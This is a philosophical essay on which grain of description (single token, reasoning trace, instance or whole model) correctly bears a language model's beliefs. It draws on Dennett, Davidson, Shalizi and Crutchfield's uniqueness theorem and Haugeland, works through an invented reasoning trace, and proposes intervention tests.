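Two grains of description may predict a model's behaviour equally well. A recent debate in linguistics gives reasons for caution about choosing between them by looking inside the network. Futrell and Mahowald argued in an earlier article that grammatical structures are real patterns in Dennett's sense, whether or not a brain or a network has a circuit for each one. They answer that article's critics in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026).

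Nefdt and Ladyman suggested that Futrell and Mahowald's argument had Dennett's idea backwards. In the Game of Life, complicated patterns come from a simple rule, while Futrell and Mahowald describe a tidy theory of something messy. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a better comparison is belief, which is also messy underneath. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to each belief, and people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it.

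Raphaël Millière, another commentator, was broadly sympathetic to Futrell and Mahowald but thought they undersold mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Futrell and Mahowald value this work, especially experiments that alter part of a network and observe the effect. But they doubt it will always reveal which algorithm is the real one, and they warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

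If they are right about belief, we shouldn't expect to find one circuit per belief and use it to determine the right grain. Researchers have found relevant structure at every grain, including planned rhymes within a forward pass, early signs of the answer in a trace, and personas that recur across conversations. We can't use Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to choose between these grains. A state can guide what the model writes in a single trace, but checking for uniformity requires looking across many topics, and so usually many contexts.

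Inner structure can still help with particular cases. Suppose that at token 400 of the invented trace, researchers found a state that seemed to represent B as the answer. They could suppress it and let the trace continue. If the text no longer contained arguments for B but the forced answers stayed at 70% C, the model was probably only trying out the case for B. If the forced answers moved further towards C, the state was functioning partly as a belief. The researchers could also look for the state in the 20 fresh runs. If it had the same effects there, that would be a reason to attribute the leaning towards B to the model in general. If it appeared only after these 400 tokens, the leaning would be specific to this trace.

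A representationalist could use such results to help decide what the model believed, while an interpretationist would treat them as more evidence about how it would behave. Either way, the researchers would have to take into account the complexity of the method that found the state, because a flexible enough probe could find "B" almost anywhere, just as a long enough table could match the states of a cooling stone to the moves of a chess game.

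## Whether several grains can be equally correct

If neither prediction nor inner structure picks out a single grain, several may be correct. Two descriptions that seem to conflict can both be correct in at least three ways.

Different grains may predict different behaviour. McAllister describes measurements of photosynthesis in evergreen conifers that show daily, multi-day and seasonal patterns. Botanists attribute the daily pattern to pigments that change form with the light, the multi-day pattern to how much water the leaves hold in warm and cold spells, and the seasonal pattern to the balance between chlorophyll and carotenoids. Botanists have no reason to ask which pattern is the real one, since each accounts for changes that the others don't.

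Two interpretations may also mean the same thing and just use different scales. Davidson thought this was true of equally good interpretations of a person. He and Dennett both accepted W. V. Quine's principle of the indeterminacy of translation, which says that two manuals for translating someone's language could fit everything the person says and does and still differ, with no fact about which was right. Many philosophers found this shocking, but Davidson didn't, because he compared it to measuring temperature. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and this doesn't mean that temperature isn't real. We use numbers to keep track of temperatures, and infinitely many scales would do. We use our own sentences to keep track of other people's thoughts, and more than one set of sentences might do. The rule $F = \tfrac{9}{5}C + 32$ converts any Celsius reading into Fahrenheit,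 so two forecasters who use different scales need never disagree about a bet.

Finally, two descriptions may make conflicting predictions about the same behaviour and do equally well. Dennett thought Davidson had overlooked this possibility.

### Brown and Jones on Ella

In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones, who earlier bet on the series of dots, each interpret a woman called Ella by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to her, such as the belief that she should get her queen out early at chess. Each uses this interpretation to bet on what Ella will do. The two interpretations agree in outline but not in every detail, because Brown and Jones have idealised her in different ways.

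Dennett imagines two people who use different theories to place bets. When they make the same bet, both may win, or both may lose and attribute the loss to noise. When they bet differently, one may win or both may lose. Dennett supposes that each wins some of these bets, in no pattern that would help either of them improve, though somebody who saw only one bet might think the winner had the better theory.

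The disagreements can be serious. Brown may predict that Ella will decide to kill herself, while Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett doesn't think this proves Brown's interpretation was better. Jones treats the mistake as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order steak or lobster.

Dennett accepts that a close look at Ella would have favoured Brown, at least in the last few seconds before the act, and he allows that enough detail might have settled the matter much earlier. But anyone who examined her in that much detail would have left the intentional stance for the design stance or the physical stance. Brown and Jones had both chosen to ignore such details so that they could make practical predictions.

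Dennett thought some interpretations were better than others. An interpretation is doubtful if it has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil because of a fantasy that itself needs explaining. But when two interpretations are both compact and reliable in the long run, he thought "nothing deeper would settle the issue", and an observer would have to choose between them on practical grounds.

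A footnote describes a stranger case, in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but think it is carrying out different computations. Both have to admit that it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett thought there was no answer as to which computation it was really carrying out. The two people would make the same bets on the machine's behaviour, but they differ in more than the scale they use, because they would want to repair different things.

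### Conflicts between grains

In the invented case, the text at token 400 supported B, but 70% of the forced answers and 70% of the fresh runs gave C. "The model believes B" predicts the next 1,500 tokens better, and "the model believes C" predicts fresh runs better. Both descriptions can be right because they predict different behaviour. This case is much more like the daily and seasonal patterns in the conifers than like Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella.

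The two sentences still sound contradictory because both are about "the model". But one says that this instance believes B 400 tokens into its trace, and the other says that the model leans towards C across the contexts in which people ask it this question. Similarly, one juror can be sure that the defendant is innocent while the jury leans towards a conviction.

Davidson's comparison to a change of scale doesn't fit these descriptions, because no rule converts one into the other. The model's 70% leaning can be restated as odds of 7 to 3, but nobody can work out from it the argument at token 400 of a particular run.

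Distinguishing between believers can also become an excuse for failed predictions, since an interpreter who predicted C and got B could always say that a different believer had answered. As with fragments of belief, adding a believer should save more bits than describing it takes.

### Two readings of one trace

Two interpretations are rivals only if they describe the same believer at the same time. Suppose one interpreter says the instance believed B and changed its mind at token 1,900, while another says it believed C throughout and was only writing out doubts. If the only evidence is the trace and its final answer, both readings may fit that evidence about equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if somebody intervened.

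| Intervention | If the instance believed B | If it believed C and wrote out doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an answer at token 1,000 | Usually B | Usually C |
| Add a note at token 1,000 that option B is a misprint | It searches for a new answer | It soon settles on C |
| Add strong evidence against C at token 1,000 | It carries on towards B | It searches for a new answer |
| Ask a further question that depends on the answer | It works from B | It works from C |
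| Replace the sentence at token 1,900 that turns to C | It ends in B more often | It mostly ends in C anyway |

These tests are all imperfect because, like a forced answer, they put new text into the context. But an experimenter can run each test hundreds of times on exact copies of the trace without leaving the intentional stance. Nobody can run repeated tests on exact copies of Ella, so interpreters of a language model are less likely to end up with a tie just because they ran out of evidence.

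A true tie would have to remain a tie after such tests. Suppose the interpreters agree on 100 new tests with two possible results each, and each interpreter gives every prediction an 80% chance of being right. In 80 tests they make the same prediction, and it is right 70 times. In the other 20 they disagree, and each is right 10 times, so both are right 80 times in total. Encoding the results takes 72.2 bits with either interpreter's predictions, and if their interpretations are equally long, neither has an advantage.

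A third person can now beat both of them by averaging their probabilities. When the interpreters agree, the average is still 80%, and when they disagree, it is 50%. Encoding the results this way takes 65.8 bits. The same thing happens whenever two different sets of probabilities tie. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the interpreters gave to what actually happened, then

$$-\log_2\frac{p+q}{2} \;\le\; \frac{-\log_2 p - \log_2 q}{2},$$

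and the two sides are equal only when $p = q$.

The averager has to state both interpretations, but averaging saves 6.4 bits per 100 tests, so over a long enough series the savings will exceed the extra bits this takes. Dennett was therefore too quick to suppose that neither gambler could improve. Brown could do better by being less confident whenever Jones disagreed. This doesn't remove the indeterminacy, though, because somebody who bets at even odds on what Ella will do hasn't given a third account of what she intends. The average would become a rival interpretation only if it could be restated as one coherent set of beliefs, for example that the instance was undecided between B and C.

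### The uniqueness theorem

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that a process has only one description that predicts it as well as possible and is as simple as possible, which is a reason to doubt that several grains can be equally correct. They think Dennett was the first to make inexact prediction central to an account of what patterns are. But they point out that his account lacks mathematical detail and deals with a single frame, whereas noise is easier to treat through the probabilities of everything a process might produce.

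Take a process that produces one symbol after another. At any moment it has a history $h$, which fixes a probability for every possible future $f$. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for futures of every length:

$$h \sim h' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(f \mid h) = P(f \mid h') \ \text{for every } f.$$

A machine that repeats 001 forever has three causal states, because what it prints after a long history depends only on which of the three points in the cycle it has reached.

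Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the complexity of a set of states by the average number of bits it takes to record which state the process is in:

$$C = -\sum_i P(i)\log_2 P(i).$$

The machine spends a third of its time in each state, so $C = \log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

The proof compares causal states with every other way of sorting histories into groups. If a group mixes histories from two causal states, predictions from that group must use a blend of two different sets of probabilities, which on average leaves more uncertainty. A method that predicts as well as possible therefore never mixes causal states. It can split them into smaller groups, but that takes more bits without improving prediction. So nothing equally predictive is simpler than the causal states, and anything equally predictive and equally simple sorts histories in the same way, except perhaps histories with zero probability.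 *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any other optimal predictor as a disguised version of the causal states.

That sounds much more like Davidson's temperature scales than like Brown and Jones. A note in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, which discusses Dennett's work on patterns, originally joked that Quine was "saved for another day" because uniqueness had not been proved. An addendum reports the proof but leaves open what it means for Quine or Dennett.

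Dennett can still hold that several grains are correct, partly because the best grain depends on what one wants to predict. Someone who only needs the next digit of 001001001 can merge the two states in which that digit is 0, which reduces $C$ to 0.92 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a predictor concerned only with short futures loses nothing by such a merger. The simplest description for predicting one token may therefore be coarser than the simplest one for predicting a whole trace, and each can be the best for its own task.

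Causal states also depend on what the observer measures. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore consider fluids, which physicists can describe by overall quantities such as temperature and pressure or by the density at each point. They conclude that both descriptions are correct because they answer different questions, and that "Nature has no preferred questions". By the same reasoning, an observer who records only a model's final answers will generally find different causal states from one who records every sentence.

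Shalizi and Moore compare levels by calculating the fraction of the information in a state that makes a difference to the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon, the fraction is 0.87 for the internal energy, measured every millisecond, and 0.5 for the exact state of all the molecules, measured every nanosecond. Ranking grains by this fraction would depend on the time step, since at steps of a millisecond the fraction for the exact state of the molecules is close to zero. With a reasoning model, choosing the time step, such as whether to predict the next token or the next thousand, is already most of the choice of grain.

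The theorem is also limited to descriptions that predict as well as possible. For a language model, such a description would have to separate almost any two contexts, because even an extra comma usually changes some later probability slightly. "Believes B" groups thousands of these contexts together, which introduces some errors. Shalizi and Crutchfield suggest that each degree of accuracy has its own simplest machine, ranging from one with a single state to one with the full set of causal states. They leave open what this "prediction frontier" looks like.

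Different grains can be equally good when none is fully accurate. Suppose one past coin toss fixes the next digit and another fixes the digit after that. An observer who can remember only one toss may choose either. Each choice allows one certain prediction and one guess, so both are equally good, although observers who remember different tosses will bet differently. The theorem guarantees a unique answer only for an observer who can remember both tosses.

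$C$ also leaves out computation. It counts the bits needed to record a state, but not the work of finding out which state a history belongs to or what will follow from it. Jones's quick and careless bets made sense because that work takes time. The observers Dennett cared about have limited time for it, so the theorem doesn't rule out the indeterminacy he described.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same over time. A reasoning trace isn't stationary, since it has a beginning and an end. But Shalizi and Moore need only the weaker assumption that a given history leads to the same probabilities whenever it occurs. A language model at a fixed temperature comes close to meeting this assumption, since its weights and context determine the probabilities.

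### Redundant grains

Ladyman and Ross's rule against redundancy might still exclude all but one grain. As McAllister reads it, the rule allows at most one real pattern in any set of data. For the conifers, it would exclude at least two of the three patterns, which seems a better reason to doubt the rule than the botanists.

A milder rule would drop a grain only if it adds nothing to the others. This rule would keep both the trace and the model in Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, because each added something to the other.

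The single token prediction does worse, because a belief ascribed to it either restates one of its probabilities or needs evidence from other tokens.

### Does the observer's purpose decide?

If our purposes determine which grain we use, beliefs may seem to be only convenient devices for prediction, which is a form of instrumentalism. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoids explaining how the intentional level is related to the physical ones. McAllister insists more generally that a test for real patterns can't depend on what observers want. We couldn't decide, for instance, that only patterns with less than 10% noise correspond to something in the world. Dennett declined to call his view instrumentalism or realism because he thought the view was clearer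 than either label.

One reply is that our purposes determine which question we ask, but not its answer. Shalizi and Moore make this point about entropy, which some physicists have treated as a measure of what we don't know. They point out that if entropy were only that, an ice cube would melt when someone knew little enough about it. We choose what to measure, but the physics determines which states predict it best. Similarly, a doctor may choose to follow one conversation with a model, but that choice doesn't make the instance lean towards a particular diagnosis.

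Some choices of grain also work better than others. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled themselves into "snakes" that swam about and picked up loose spheres, and one of the physicists joked that a snake had a bad temper. The physics of the snakes is completely understood, but it is hard to watch one without thinking that it is hunting. Beim Graben argues that an observer chooses which details to ignore, but a higher level of description emerges only if the choice picks out something stable. On his account, true believers are systems that we can still interpret as believers when the conditions of observation change.

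An interpreter can check a reading of a reasoning trace by comparing forced answers, further questions and uninterrupted continuations. If all three favour C, the result doesn't depend much on the interpreter's method, but if only the forced answers do, interrupting the model may have produced the result.

Both replies work well when two grains answer different questions. They help less with a true tie, where practical convenience would also decide the answer. It is hard to see how there could be a fact about which pattern was what the instance believed, even if both patterns are real.

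### Haugeland on recognising a pattern

To compare descriptions in bits, we need an agreed list of data. "Pattern and Being", John Haugeland's critique of Dennett, raises a problem about where such lists come from. A reader called Pierre-Normand explains the essay's argument in an online discussion opened by Streetlight (2016), *Reading for Feburary*.

On this account, perceiving an object means recognising a pattern, and the recognition is objective only if it can be mistaken. Standards for the whole domain make such mistakes possible. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* calls chess perhaps the paradigm of such a domain. A rook can have any shape, since people can play with bottle tops, but it has to move as a rook. If a player thinks they saw one move diagonally, they saw wrongly, the piece wasn't a rook, or somebody broke the rules. Recognising rooks requires some grasp of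 the rules, and the rules need pieces to apply to, so neither the rules nor the pieces come first. The standard for beliefs is rationality. We can ascribe a particular belief only against a background of behaviour that makes sense as a whole.

Another reader in the discussion points out that even a pattern of dots depends on treating the dots as its elements. In a country where everyone was blind, the dots would have to be raised.

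A similar problem arises with a reasoning trace, because someone has to read the sentences and recognise what they support before anyone can count how many support B. Dennett's case of Ella also requires interpretation, since the points in Brown's and Jones's patterns stand for her beliefs, not her bodily movements. Description length therefore can't replace interpretation, because it depends on interpretation for its data.

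I don't think this makes the comparison subjective, since several readers can classify the same sentences independently, and their classifications can prove useless for predicting what comes next. Haugeland wasn't trying to show that patterns are subjective either, but *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* argues that he gives unequal roles to two kinds of skill in recognising things, and that this leaves our relation to the world too close to a matter of convention.

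Haugeland's requirement that something must be able to go wrong counts against the smallest grain, the single token prediction, but gives no reason to prefer either the trace or the model over the other. A single token prediction has no parts that could conflict, so it's hard to say what would show that we had misread it. A trace can contradict itself for no reason, and a model can fail to make sense across contexts, as GPT-5.2 did with its verdicts about the car.

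### Too many believers

If several grains are correct, a single act seems to come from too many believers. When a model prints "C", the instance, the conversation thread, the persona and the model might all count as having answered. Philosophers have a similar puzzle about people. If a person isn't the same thing as the human organism in their chair, both seem to be thinking the person's thoughts.

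Two descriptions can overlap and both be correct. A glider in the Game of Life consists of five live cells, and the glider isn't a sixth thing for an eater to consume. When a president signs a treaty, both the president and the country have acted, but there is only one treaty. Similarly, we can say that an instance and a model both gave the answer, as long as we don't treat them as two independent causes of it.

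We can also refuse to count believers that explain nothing extra, as Keeling and Street did with the queen and the bard. This probably rules out a single forward pass as a believer, but it doesn't obviously rule out the instance or the model, because each helps to predict something that the other doesn't.

A harder case is a sentence such as "I was wrong about B", written at token 1,900. The sentence is true if "I" refers to the instance and the instance had believed B, but false if "I" refers to the model, which leaned towards C all along. An interpreter can't tell from the words alone which is meant. If the instance is correcting itself, the correction should affect the rest of this conversation, but there is no reason to expect any change in other conversations.

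Sometimes the number of believers itself seems to matter, for example when a user asks the same question in 20 fresh conversations and wants to know how many opinions that amounts to. Counting instances gives 20, and counting models gives one. But the user mainly needs to know how far the answers share the same errors. If the errors in $n$ numerical estimates are equally large on average and any two have correlation $\rho$, then averaging the estimates is as accurate as averaging

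$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 estimates and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9.
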